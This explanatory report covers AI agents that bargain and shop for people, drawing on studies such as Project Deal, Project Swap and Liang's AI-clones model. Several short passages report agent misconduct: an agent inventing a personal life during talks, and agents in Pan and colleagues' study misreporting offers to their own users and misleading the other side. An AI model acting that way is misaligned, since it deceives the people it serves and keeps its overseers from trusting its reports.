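About 73 percent of the variation in how agents split the surplus depended on whose instructions they followed, according to Bronevetsky (2026), who took notes on a talk by Imas, so sharing a model did not make everyone's negotiating alike. Measured traits of the people who wrote the instructions, such as personality, demographics and negotiating experience, accounted for about 17 percent of the variation. The wording of the instructions, which the researchers converted into numbers with a language model, accounted for 63 percent. These shares overlap because the agents had no information about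 the writers, so a trait could affect the deal only through the instructions.

Imas and colleagues call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency". The advantages people have when they bargain in person do not simply carry over to their agents. Women did worse than men as sellers when they negotiated themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's. Delegation also weakened the norm of splitting the surplus evenly. According to eLLMo, about 35 percent of deals between people split it evenly, compared with only about 14 percent of deals between agents.

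eLLMo reports that the overall variance of the agents' results was 16.5 percent higher than that of the human negotiators' results, which makes the typical distance from the average only about 8 percent larger. The evidence that agents do not produce uniform outcomes is stronger than the evidence that they increase inequality.

The stakes were also low. Someone whose agents got half the surplus in both roles earned a $2 bonus, and someone whose agents got all of it earned $4. Some of the variation probably reflects how hard people tried for that money. A firm would have more reason to test its prompt, and it could copy a good one or buy an agent someone else had already set up. According to Bronevetsky's notes, the differences should shrink as developers train agents specifically to negotiate. Until then, a weak prompt can do more damage than a weak human negotiator, because a company may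 use the same prompt with 2,000 suppliers at once.

It is unclear how far the result applies in other settings. Bargaining instructions made little difference in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where agents traded employees' belongings for them. The choice of model may also matter. Imas and colleagues found little change when they used better models, but Liang and Xu, who gave every agent the same basic prompt, found large differences between companies' models. When the same model bargained for both sides, the buyer received on average 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The two findings may differ because a detailed playbook leaves the model less to decide. A manager who writes only a short instruction may unknowingly choose a bargaining style when choosing a model.

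### When both sides send a tougher agent

Hadfield and Koh recall Schelling's 1960 argument that a principal can gain by delegating the bargaining to someone with different incentives, typically someone less desperate to reach a deal. If the other side knows that this agent will walk away from an offer the principal would have accepted, it has a reason to offer more. People who hire human negotiators can choose only among the temperaments available, but with AI agents they can in principle choose the preferences themselves.

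Suppose the biscuit-tin maker would pay up to $100,000 for a load of tinplate, and the mill would sell for anything above $90,000. Two ordinary agents agree on $95,000, which leaves each side $5,000 better off. A tough agent refuses any deal that gives its side less than $7,000 of the $10,000 surplus. The price is $97,000 if only the mill sends a tough agent, and $93,000 if only the tin maker does. If both do, the mill's agent won't go below $97,000 and the tin maker's won't go above $93,000, so they make no deal.

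| | Mill sends an ordinary agent | Mill sends a tough agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tin maker sends an ordinary agent | $5,000 each | Tin maker $3,000, mill $7,000 |
| Tin maker sends a tough agent | Tin maker $7,000, mill $3,000 | No deal, nothing for either |

A tough agent earns more than an ordinary one only when the other side's agent is ordinary. If the tin maker knows that the mill has sent a tough agent, she does better to send an ordinary one and take $3,000. Suppose instead that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and let t be the chance that the other side's agent is tough. An ordinary agent then earns 5,000(1 − t) + 3,000t dollars on average, and a tough one earns 7,000(1 − t). The two are equal when t = 0.4, so in the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each sends a tough agent 40 percent of the time. Both agents are tough in 16 percent of cases,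 and the deal is lost. Each side expects $4,200, compared with the $5,000 each would get if both sent ordinary agents.

If the talks fail, the agents could report back, and the manager and the mill's owner could settle at $95,000 themselves. But if the mill expects the manager to step in, it has no reason to fear her agent's refusal and can hold out until she does. Calling in a person when talks break down protects a firm from losing good deals, but it also removes the advantage of a tough agent. For a retailer with 2,000 small suppliers, that advantage may be worth more than the few deals it loses. The tin maker would probably prefer to be called, because she needs the tinplate.

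Liang and Xu found that a milder version of the same choice has a large effect. Their prompts told each agent how much it and the other side would lose by waiting another round. What a firm really loses by waiting depends on its business, but it can put any figure it likes in the prompt. These delay figures explained 90 percent of the variation that the researchers' deliberate changes produced in how the surplus was divided.

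Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining by alternating offers explains why patience is worth so much. Let d be the fraction of a deal's value that remains for the side making the first offer if it waits one more round, and e the same fraction for the other side. In equilibrium the first side gets

(1 − e)/(1 − de)

of the surplus. If both fractions are 0.8, its share is 56 percent. If it acts as though its own fraction were 0.95, and the other side believes this, the share rises to 83 percent. If the other side answers by raising its fraction to 0.95 as well, the share falls back to 51 percent. In the model they still agree at once, so the contest in patience costs them nothing.

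The agents in Liang and Xu's experiment reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the researchers' assumptions about how much value waiting destroys, the delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the best possible surplus. The researchers treat this range as a stress test, not an estimate, because a round between two agents may take only seconds. Feigned patience or impatience is also harder to use outside the laboratory, where the other side has no reason to believe the figure.

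Hadfield and Koh warn that freedom to shape agents' preferences could lead to a race to the bottom in which the two sides destroy the surplus they are bargaining over. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, also model agent design as a game whose equilibria can harm everyone, and propose mediation to realign designers' incentives with the common good. In the tinplate example, a mediator that both firms trusted could ask each for its true limit and set the price halfway between the two. Each firm would still have a reason to misstate its limit, so the mediator would need rules that make honest answers more profitable.

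## Project Deal: agents that traded employees' belongings

For one week in December 2025, AI agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Unlike the used-car experiment, in which nobody owned the car, this test used real goods. Anthropic published the results in April 2026.

Before the market opened, each employee talked to Claude for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers shaped the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company paid them that amount as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent.

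The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The system gave them turns at random, and an agent could use its turn to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The agents had to find trading partners themselves and bargain in ordinary language. Employees could not intervene, and no agent asked its owner to approve a deal. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

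The employees offered about 575 items. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 each. People then brought in their things and exchanged them.

The employees set their agents' goals, but described them only briefly. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another employee told her agent to buy itself a gift for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. A third employee's agent offered a free day with her dog. The day took place, even though one of the agents had invented details about its personal life during the talks, including a recent move to a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

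### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, the mixed markets, each person's agent had an equal chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees did not know how the markets differed, or that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, until they had answered a survey.

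Without random assignment, the comparison would be hard to trust, because people who pick a better agent may also own better things or give clearer instructions. Random assignment removes that link on average. With only 69 people, though, Opus could still end up by chance with the owners of the most desirable items. The researchers therefore compared each person's results with Opus to the same person's results with Haiku, using the formula

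number of deals = the person's usual number + k if the agent runs on Opus.

The person's usual number of deals, which statisticians call a person fixed effect, accounts for everything about her that stays the same between markets, such as what she owns and what she told Claude. Suppose one employee makes seven deals with Opus and five with Haiku, and another makes three with Opus and one with Haiku. The first employee trades much more, but both comparisons give an estimate of 2 for k. An employee who had the same model in both mixed markets adds no information about k.

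For prices, the researchers compared each item with itself:

price = the item's usual price + an adjustment for the market + s if Opus sells − b if Opus buys.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, so the researchers could also compare prices for the same item. In that comparison, having Opus as the buyer lowered the price by only $2.45. The rest of the gap may come from differences in what the two groups of buyers bought, or from an advantage that Opus sellers have specifically over Haiku buyers.

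### What the stronger model was worth

Employees represented by Opus made about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. That is a large difference, since the average employee took part in 5.4 deals in the real market, counting both sales and purchases. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each price difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. Items were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but that difference could be due to chance.

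By the formula, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal raises the price by 23 cents, so the price effects nearly cancel. A better agent therefore improves its owner's price mainly when the other side's agent is worse. The extra deals may come from trades that Haiku would miss, which would be a gain for the whole market, or from Opus reaching the same buyers first. A comparison within mixed markets does not show which.

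Anthropic adds that the price effects may overstate the effect of the model itself, because the completed deals were not a random sample and Opus may have found better opportunities. This hardly matters to an owner, since finding a keen buyer is part of what she wants from an agent.

The sale of a folding bike, about ten years old and in need of repair, shows how much the price could depend on which model was selling. In an all-Opus market, the buyer's agent advertised for a bike of any kind and said it could pay up to $100. The seller's agent asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed to the tyres and the latch and offered $55, and they settled on $65. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38, which is $27 less. That difference is ten times the average effect for sellers, so most people with Haiku lost much less on a sale.

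Weaker agents also got worse terms in other experiments. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents bargain over cars, electronics and homes. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with one received 7 to 14 percent less. Buyers probably lost less because both sides knew the retail price and two strong agents settled only about 6 percent below it, so a weak buyer had little discount to lose. An old bike has no retail price, which may be why using Haiku cost buyers in Project Deal about as much as it cost sellers.

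Both of Project Deal's models came from the same company. General ability predicts bargaining skill less reliably when models come from different companies. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took the larger share of the surplus whether it bought or sold, but Alibaba's top model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the top models of OpenAI and Google. Someone who picks an agent by its general ranking could therefore end up with a poor seller.

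### Judging an agent by its results

A principal who cannot follow the bargaining may also have trouble judging her agent by the result. The owner of the bike would ordinarily see only the $38, which may look like a reasonable price for a broken bike.

In the survey, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced and 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction, also rated on a seven-point scale, was 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

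Employees also ranked the four markets by what their agents had bought and sold for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus market higher and 11 ranked their Haiku market higher. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage.

The fairness ratings support this conclusion better than the rankings do. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Even if two thirds of all users preferred their Opus results, a study of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. The 11 were also not necessarily mistaken, since someone may reasonably prefer a market in which she got a book she wanted to one in which she saved $5. However, the employees saw the results of all four markets side by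 side, so they had far more information than a principal normally has.

Prices also vary too much for most people to detect a weak agent on their own. In the mixed markets, 44 items sold once through Opus and once through Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. The reported p-value of 0.011 implies that this difference had a standard deviation of about $9 across items. With that much variation, a seller would need to sell about 25 items twice, once with each agent, for an even chance of a statistically significant result, but the average employee sold 2.7 items in the real market.

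A retailer with 2,000 small suppliers can assign two agents to its contracts at random and soon learn which one gets better terms. The owner of a workshop with a single contract cannot make this comparison, however carefully she reads the result, so she has little evidence for deciding whether to use her right to replace her agent.

If principals can't recognise a weak agent, market rules might protect them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposals: a baseline service for people with few resources, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. In Project Deal, pairing agents of similar ability would have removed nearly all of the price disadvantage, but it would also have cut people with Haiku off from about half of their possible trading partners in the mixed markets. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*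 calls it an open question whether unequal agents are worse than the inequalities people already face.

### What a principal adds by staying involved

Project Deal did not test whether employees would have done better by staying in touch with their agents. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to measure the effect of such contact. In half of them, the agents worked from written descriptions of what their users wanted. In the other half, one side had a user, played by a language model, who could brief the agent, answer its questions and refuse the final deal.

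The side with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average. A user who took part only in an opening consultation raised the payout by 7.0 percent, and one who only sent messages such as "I'll leave it to you" did not raise it. The employees in Project Deal, who gave an interview and then stepped back, most resembled the user who took part only at the start. The benefit of having a user was largest when the two sides haggled over a single sum, and absent in two games where they divided several goods that each side valued differently.

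Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gained the most from having a user, at 19 percent. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7 percent, which could be due to chance. People with weak agents may therefore benefit most from staying involved. However, Pan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, play the user, so Haiku was probably taking advice from a stronger model. An employee who has never sold a bike might help less. The other side also had no user, and some of the gain might disappear if both sides had one.

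User involvement also had a drawback. In 14.3 percent of games, agents behaved badly toward their own users, for instance by reporting an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Misleading statements and other misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled. This misconduct was unrelated to the payout, so a principal who checks only the final price would not find it. Similarly, the outcome in Project Deal would not have revealed the invented house move, because the two colleagues and the dog still had a pleasant day.

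### Why aggressive instructions made no clear difference

In the interviews, one employee asked his agent to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Claude read the interviews and identified the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, and Anthropic compared their results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers were 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, but both differences could be due to chance. Aggressive sellers' items also sold for about $6 more, but their owners had set asking prices about $26 higher. After the researchers adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, which could also be due to chance.

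The agents did follow their instructions. For example, the employee who bought the bike had asked his agent to play "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it stayed in character throughout the bargaining.

Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The data support this conclusion less firmly than the finding about the models. The company assigned the models at random, but people chose their own instructions, so aggressive bargainers may differ from the others in ways that also affect prices. The estimates are also imprecise. The one for aggressive buyers has a margin of error of about $4 either way, so they could have saved as much as $3 an item, more than a better model saved them. Finally, an asking price is an instruction, so a comparison that adjusts for asking prices leaves out the most direct way for an owner to tell her agent to get more.

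Instructions did matter in the used-car experiment by Imas and colleagues and in the tournament run by Vaccaro and colleagues. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between Project Deal's findings and the used-car results.

One likely reason is that people put different amounts of effort into their instructions. Participants in the used-car experiment wrote whole playbooks and could test them repeatedly, whereas an employee in Project Deal made a remark or two in a short interview. Imas and colleagues also counted every difference between playbooks, including opening offers and rules for making concessions, while Anthropic looked only at whether the instructions were aggressive. Comparing averages can also hide opposing effects. For example, the tournament's dominant agents got better terms but made fewer deals.

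Whether the model or the instructions appear more important also depends on how much each varies. The model can't explain any differences in results if everyone uses the same one, and instructions can explain very little if they are all brief and similar. Liang and Xu got large effects from the delay figures in their prompts, so a number that enters an agent's calculations may matter more than a request for a certain tone. Still, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, again found that the model made more difference than the instructions, so the result in Project Deal was probably not just an accident of a small sample.

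### Colleagues, small sums and no cheats

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, and they were trading with colleagues they would see again, so they had good reason to be patient with the agents and fair to one another. Most said they would take part again, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service, but people who had not volunteered might be less keen.

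They also had little to lose. An employee who bought and sold 2.7 items would have lost about $14 on prices by having Haiku instead of Opus, plus the value of the missed deals. Few people would look into a loss of that size, especially after receiving $100 to spend. Someone selling a house would probably get a valuation and compare offers, so unnoticed losses may not grow in proportion to the price. They may be more common in small purchases, where the possible savings don't justify the effort of checking.

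Nobody in Project Deal set out to cheat the agents either. Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive, and warns that companies might learn to attract agents' attention or trick them into revealing information. This happened in a simple form in experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where some buyers' agents disclosed their budgets when the seller's agent asked, and then paid more than the retail price. In Project Deal, the agent that wanted a bike announced its $100 limit unprompted. The colleague's agent that replied asked for $75, but a dealer's agent might have asked for the full $100.

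## Project Swap: what an agent must know about the person it acts for

An agent can bargain well and still buy the wrong thing, as one did in Project Deal when it bought its principal a second snowboard. In September 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up, Project Swap, which measured how much agents learn about their principals from a short conversation.

Employees at six offices each brought in a book they wanted to give away. They spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, then sent an agent to an open trading floor to pitch the book, haggle and make deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a summer read they would enjoy. Each participant also ranked ten books by their own interest in them, so the researchers could compare this ranking with the agent's.

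### What 61 percent agreement means

Ten books make 45 pairs. An agent puts each pair either in the same order as its principal or in the opposite order. The agents agreed with their principals on 61 percent of pairs, or about 27 of the 45, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Statisticians measure the agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation, here

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs,

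which comes to about 0.22. Guessing gives 0 on average, and identical rankings give 1.

The result is a weak basis for choosing a book, though Anthropic calls it surprisingly good for such a short conversation. If a reader's liking for books and her agent's estimates of it both follow a bell curve, the book the agent ranks first will on average be about her fourth favourite of the ten, while a random pick would average between fifth and sixth. The conversation therefore closes about a third of the gap between a random pick and her own first choice.

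She would have trouble detecting this from her own agent's ranking, since a random ordering of ten books gets at least 27 pairs right about a quarter of the time. The measure also gives every pair the same weight. Swapping her first and second choices counts the same as swapping her ninth and tenth, but only a mistake at the top changes which book the agent tries hardest to get. She also ranked the books by her interests, so the ranking records what she expected to enjoy, which may differ from what she enjoys when she reads them.

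Longer interviews can produce a better likeness. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of people, describes a study by Park and colleagues that interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an agent from each interview. The agents reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored about 70 percent. If someone repeats 80 percent of her own answers, a score of 85 percent means the agent gets 68 percent of them right. The study measured survey answers, so we can't tell from it how much a two-hour interview would add to the 61 percent for books.

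### Lack of information or poor trading

Anthropic found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mostly because the agents did not know enough about the participants. Because people had ranked the books themselves, researchers can separate the losses caused by poor trading from those caused by agents not knowing what people wanted.

Suppose the best possible distribution of the books would give the readers 100 points of enjoyment in total. The distribution that looks best from the agents' estimates would give them 70, and the one the agents actually reach gives them 65. Missing information then accounts for 30 of the lost points and trading for 5. The two losses are not fully separate, because better-informed agents might compete harder for the same few popular books and lose more in the trading.

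The researchers also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. A rerun can show whether another model would have got a better deal, but it can't supply preferences the reader never mentioned. Paying for a stronger negotiator and spending longer on the briefing therefore address different problems for a principal.

Missing information would probably matter less in some other markets. For example, an agent selling tinplate for someone needs to know little beyond the price that person wants.

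### When two meetings beat a search of thousands

Poor information might matter less if the agent can search far more widely than its principal. The economist Annie Liang (2025) modelled this trade-off mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*. Her main example is dating, but the model also applies to hiring, finding a therapist and buying a home.

In the model, each person has k numerical traits and is therefore a point in k-dimensional space. The searcher is at the origin. Candidates are spread evenly within a distance of 1 from her, and she wants the closest. If she searches in person, she meets m random candidates and picks the closest. If she uses a platform, it represents everyone, including her, by an "AI clone", which has the person's true traits plus a random error in each. The platform picks the candidate whose clone is closest to hers, but her satisfaction depends on how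 close the real candidate is to her.

With a single trait, the closest of m people she meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. Even if a candidate's clone matches hers exactly, the candidate is about 0.056 away on average, because errors in the two clones may hide a real difference. The closest of 17 people she meets is on average 1/18 away, slightly less than 0.056, so 17 meetings beat the platform even if it has infinitely many candidates. Liang proves that for any number of traits and any size of error, some finite number of meetings beats the platform.

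With many traits, that number falls to two. The share of candidates within a distance r of her is r to the power k, where k is the number of traits. With five traits, 59 percent of candidates are within 0.9 of her, but with 100 traits fewer than 3 in 100,000 are. Close matches become so rare that the errors usually determine which candidate has the closest clone.

A single random candidate is on average k/(k + 1) away. Meeting a second person and choosing the closer one reduces the distance by

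k/((2k + 1)(k + 1)),

which is roughly 1/(2k) when k is large. The platform also improves on a random candidate, but Liang proves that its improvement shrinks faster than 1/k, however many people it searches. Beyond some number of traits, meeting two people is therefore better.

Liang's simulations, with 10,000 candidates on the platform, give the following average distances, where 0 is a perfect match:

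| Traits | Closer of two people met | Best match among 10,000 clones | One random person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.7554 | 0.1743 | 0.8333 |
| 50 | 0.9709 | 0.9126 | 0.9804 |
| 100 | 0.9849 | 0.9818 | 0.9901 |
| 150 | 0.9902 | 0.9903 | 0.9934 |
| 500 | 0.9970 | 0.9979 | 0.9980 |

(Liang gives 0.05 as the variance of the errors in these simulations, but the results fit a standard deviation of 0.05.)

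With five traits, the platform finds a much closer match than two meetings do. With 150, the two methods do almost equally well, and with 500, two meetings do better by less than a thousandth. By then, neither method does much better than picking someone at random. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt the platform, but it gives little reason to expect a good match from two meetings.

The errors are also larger than they look. As the model adds traits, the error in each trait stays the same, but the real differences in each trait shrink because all candidates stay within the same total distance. The combined error of two clones is about a fifth of the typical difference between the searcher and a candidate in one trait when there are five traits, and almost nine tenths when there are 150. If better agents made errors that shrank along with the differences, a large enough platform could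 still beat two meetings. A larger pool has limited value, but Liang notes that for any fixed number of traits, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the clones' errors approach zero.

The model assumes that the searcher judges everyone she meets without error, which favours meetings, because a real hiring manager may misjudge an applicant after an hour's interview. On the other hand, leaving out rejection favours the clones, since a candidate whose own clone can search thousands of people is more likely to turn the searcher down.

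One compromise is for the agent to draw up a shortlist of people for the principal to meet. Liang conjectures that this adds little when there are very many traits, because the shortlist would resemble a random sample, and that the principal would do better to meet one more random person. With few traits, a shortlist should help a lot.

How many traits matter depends on the choice. Liang cites research on couples suggesting that compatibility can't be reduced to a few traits. The choice of a beach read may depend mostly on the genre, the length and whether the reader has read it before. For books, then, finding out these facts is probably the more promising remedy, and an agent that knows them can make good use of a wide search.

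### People whom the software knows better

Errors also affect the people an agent chooses among. Liang divides the candidates into two equally large groups that do not differ in their real traits. One group has given the platform more data, so its clones are more accurate. In a very large population, the searcher's match is more likely to come from this group, because an inaccurate clone tends to make a close candidate appear farther away.

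The size of the advantage depends heavily on the number of traits. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the well-documented group and 0.1 for the other, and the searcher is well documented herself. With 50 traits, Liang's formula gives the two groups almost equal chances of supplying the match. With 100 traits, the match comes from the well-documented group 93 percent of the time, and with 150, almost always.

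This helps the searcher, since she is less likely to get someone who only looked suitable. It hurts people who value their privacy or have left few traces online, and they may never learn why nobody contacts them. A job applicant may be able to fix this by telling her agent more, but not by choosing a better negotiator.

### Wants left unsaid, misread or not yet formed

Whether better elicitation could take over the principal's part in setting goals depends on why the agent doesn't know what she wants.

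Sometimes she has not told the agent what it needs to know. Anthropic reports that the interviews in Project Deal did not always draw out much detail. Asking the man one question about what he already owned might have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. Longer interviews would help, as would access to a reader's shelves or past orders. If her time is worth $60 an hour, a two-hour interview costs her $120. That is far too much for one paperback, but it comes to only $1.20 a purchase if the agent uses the interview for a hundred purchases. An agent with good records could eventually make most routine purchases without asking her anything.

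A detailed profile takes time to provide and also gives manipulators more information to exploit. Hadfield and Koh list manipulation by third parties among the ways agents' choices may diverge from what people want. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, asks whether markets can allocate goods well without participants revealing everything they know and want. According to Aldridge, the main constraint on market design used to be traders' rationality, then speed, then control over the order of transactions, and is now how many dimensions of their wants participants can report. Agents could report many more dimensions than a price can express. But a buyer who tells her agent everything, including the most she would pay, has to trust it to keep some of that information private.

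Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect control within firms to shift once AI has written down local knowledge, and a shopper could also lose control in a similar way. If a platform holds the profile of her tastes, it may be in a better position than she is to decide which agent acts on them.

In other cases she has said what she wants and the agent has misread it. A reader asks for "something light", meaning a book without a war in it, and the agent looks for fewer than 200 pages. More conversation may not expose the mistake, because both sides think they have understood, but the agent can expose it by predicting which of two books she would prefer and letting her correct it. Ranking ten books this way takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, but a handful may be enough to show that she doesn't mind long books. Better elicitation can greatly reduce what she has to do here, though only she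 can say that the agent has misunderstood her.

Wants that a person forms only while choosing are harder to elicit, because they don't exist yet when the agent asks. A family tells its agent that it needs three bedrooms and a garden, then finds out at the fourth viewing that it cares most about the evening light in the kitchen. Even a long interview before the first viewing would not have uncovered this. Liang observes that people can feel more at home in one house than in another without being able to explain why.

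An agent might still predict such a want from the choices of similar families, and it might often be right. But if the family never sees the houses that the agent rejected, it may never form the want, and nobody can check the prediction. It is better to let the family see a few different houses early on, including some that don't fit the brief, and revise the instructions afterwards. Choosing then becomes a way of setting the goal, and the agent helps by selecting the viewings that would teach the family most.

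Hadfield and Koh treat the question of when an agent should fill a gap in its knowledge and when it should defer to a person as a design choice. A simple rule is to ask whenever the chance of a mistake times its cost exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an agent that is right about 61 percent of pairs must choose between two books, and the wrong one would be worth $5 less to the reader. Its expected loss from guessing is $1.95, so it should ask her if answering takes a minute of her time, which costs $1. At 85 percent accuracy, the expected loss is 75 cents, and the agent should choose without her. But if the wrong house would be worth $20,000 less to a family, even an agent that is right 99 percent of the time has an expected loss of $200 from guessing, so a three-hour visit that costs $180 is worthwhile.

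## Shopping agents, payment permissions and shops that refuse them

A shopping agent may have to decide several times during a purchase whether to ask the buyer or carry on. It takes a request, searches for products, draws up a shortlist, puts an item in the cart, enters the delivery details and pays. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which tests when agents may buy without asking, uses a similar scale, from recommending a product to purchasing it. The buyer can take over at any point. She can compare a few products if the agent stops at the shortlist, but can only accept or reject one if it stops at the checkout.

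When Google introduced a payment system for AI agents in September 2025, VentureBeat reported that agents typically did not complete a purchase unless the user manually approved it. By November 2026, Meta, OpenAI and other companies were rolling out agents that shop on a customer's instructions, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

These launches don't show how many purchases agents complete. Fortune (2025) cited early signs from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, that people who reach a shop's website from ChatGPT are better informed and more ready to buy than those who come from a Google search. But the people who come from ChatGPT follow a link and make any purchase themselves.

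The agents in *Preference Is Not Permission* had instructions to buy the item if it was suitable and to contact the user only if truly necessary. Stopping at a recommendation counted as not finishing the task. Instructions like these may lead an agent to buy before it has enough information. One safeguard in the study is a second, cheaper model that receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If this model classifies the information as insufficient, the agent can at most ask for confirmation.

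Suppose a shopper with a nut allergy has told her agent to buy snacks without asking her, and a product page has no allergen list. The second model isn't given the instruction to buy without asking, so that instruction can't make up for the missing list.

### Agents that buyers bring and agents that shops supply

A buyer can use an outside agent, such as Meta's Muse or the Assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Or she can use the shop's own agent, which has direct access to stock, prices and her past orders. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that other companies' agents tailored their choices poorly to the customer and often displayed wrong prices and delivery estimates, Fortune reported in November 2025.

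Jassy was describing competitors, but some retailers make a similar complaint about Amazon. Its Buy for Me feature sends an agent to buy products from other shops' websites. Retailers told The Information that Amazon sometimes showed shoppers out-of-date product details. Amazon replied that retailers can opt out and that the feature is an experiment meant to bring them new customers. Some of these errors may therefore arise because an agent is working on another company's website, regardless of who owns the agent.

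A shop's agent also has to consider the shop's income. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, writes that retailers like Amazon want to keep control of shoppers' attention, which they can sell to advertisers and use to pitch add-on purchases. Suppose two coffee machines cost the same, but the one the buyer would like less earns the shop $10 more because its maker pays for promotion. If she would shop elsewhere on finding out, losing the shop $300 in future profit, then recommending the worse machine is profitable on average whenever the chance of her finding out is below 10/300, or about 3 percent. The employees in Project Deal who had the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage, even though they could see the results of four markets, and someone buying one coffee machine has much less information.

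An outside agent can compare shops, so it is more likely to serve the buyer, but only if its developer has no stake in the choice. A developer that earns commissions or sells advertising has to weigh its own revenue against the buyer's interests, just as the shop does.

### What agents pick in simulated shops

An agent that serves only the buyer can still choose badly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), a study by Allouah and colleagues at Columbia University, measured what sways agents' choices by having them shop in a mock online store. The agents ran on 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that can read images and text. In a real store, the best products often appear at the top of the page, so it is hard to tell whether an agent chose a product for its quality or its position. The mock store let the researchers separate these effects by assigning positions, prices, ratings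 and labels at random.

All the models favoured products in the top row, but they favoured different columns. They were less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose one the store endorsed. Lower prices and better ratings helped, as they do with people, but how much they helped varied widely between models. A product could gain substantial market share when another AI agent made small changes to its description to appeal to these buyers.

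One can express the effect of a product's position as a difference in price. Suppose eight equally good products appear in two rows of four, and a place in the top row doubles a product's weight in the choice. Each product in the top row then sells to one buyer in six, and each product in the bottom row to one in twelve. If every dollar off the price raises a product's weight by 10 percent, a seller in the bottom row has to cut its price by a little over $7 to sell as often as one in the top row.

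The store decides where products appear and which ones it endorses, so it keeps some influence over an outside agent. But if agents avoid sponsored products, advertisers have less reason to pay for the label. A store that earns part of its income from advertising would then lose some of that income when agents replace human shoppers, even if the agents buy just as much.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) added sellers' agents, simulating a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. The customers' agents searched, asked questions, sometimes negotiated, and paid. Because the researchers invented the customers' wants and the businesses' offers, they could compare each purchase with the best one available. The agents ran on models including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

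The strongest models came close to the best possible result only when the search worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage from answering quickly as from offering better quality. If real agents behaved this way, a plumber would gain more from faster software than from better work. A buyer could tell her agent to wait for several offers and compare them, but she would then depend on it to compare them well.

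Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer models make fewer errors of some kinds. For example, the strongest models in Liang and Xu's negotiations accepted no loss-making contracts. But an agent that avoids losses may still take the first acceptable offer and miss a better one. It would be risky to assume that these biases have disappeared because models have become better at bargaining.

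### How a signed mandate works

A buyer who can't be sure what her agent will choose can at least limit what it may pay for. Google and 60 other organisations launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly for this purpose. Its common rules let shops and payment companies check an agent's permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two mandates that record this permission. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy the items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

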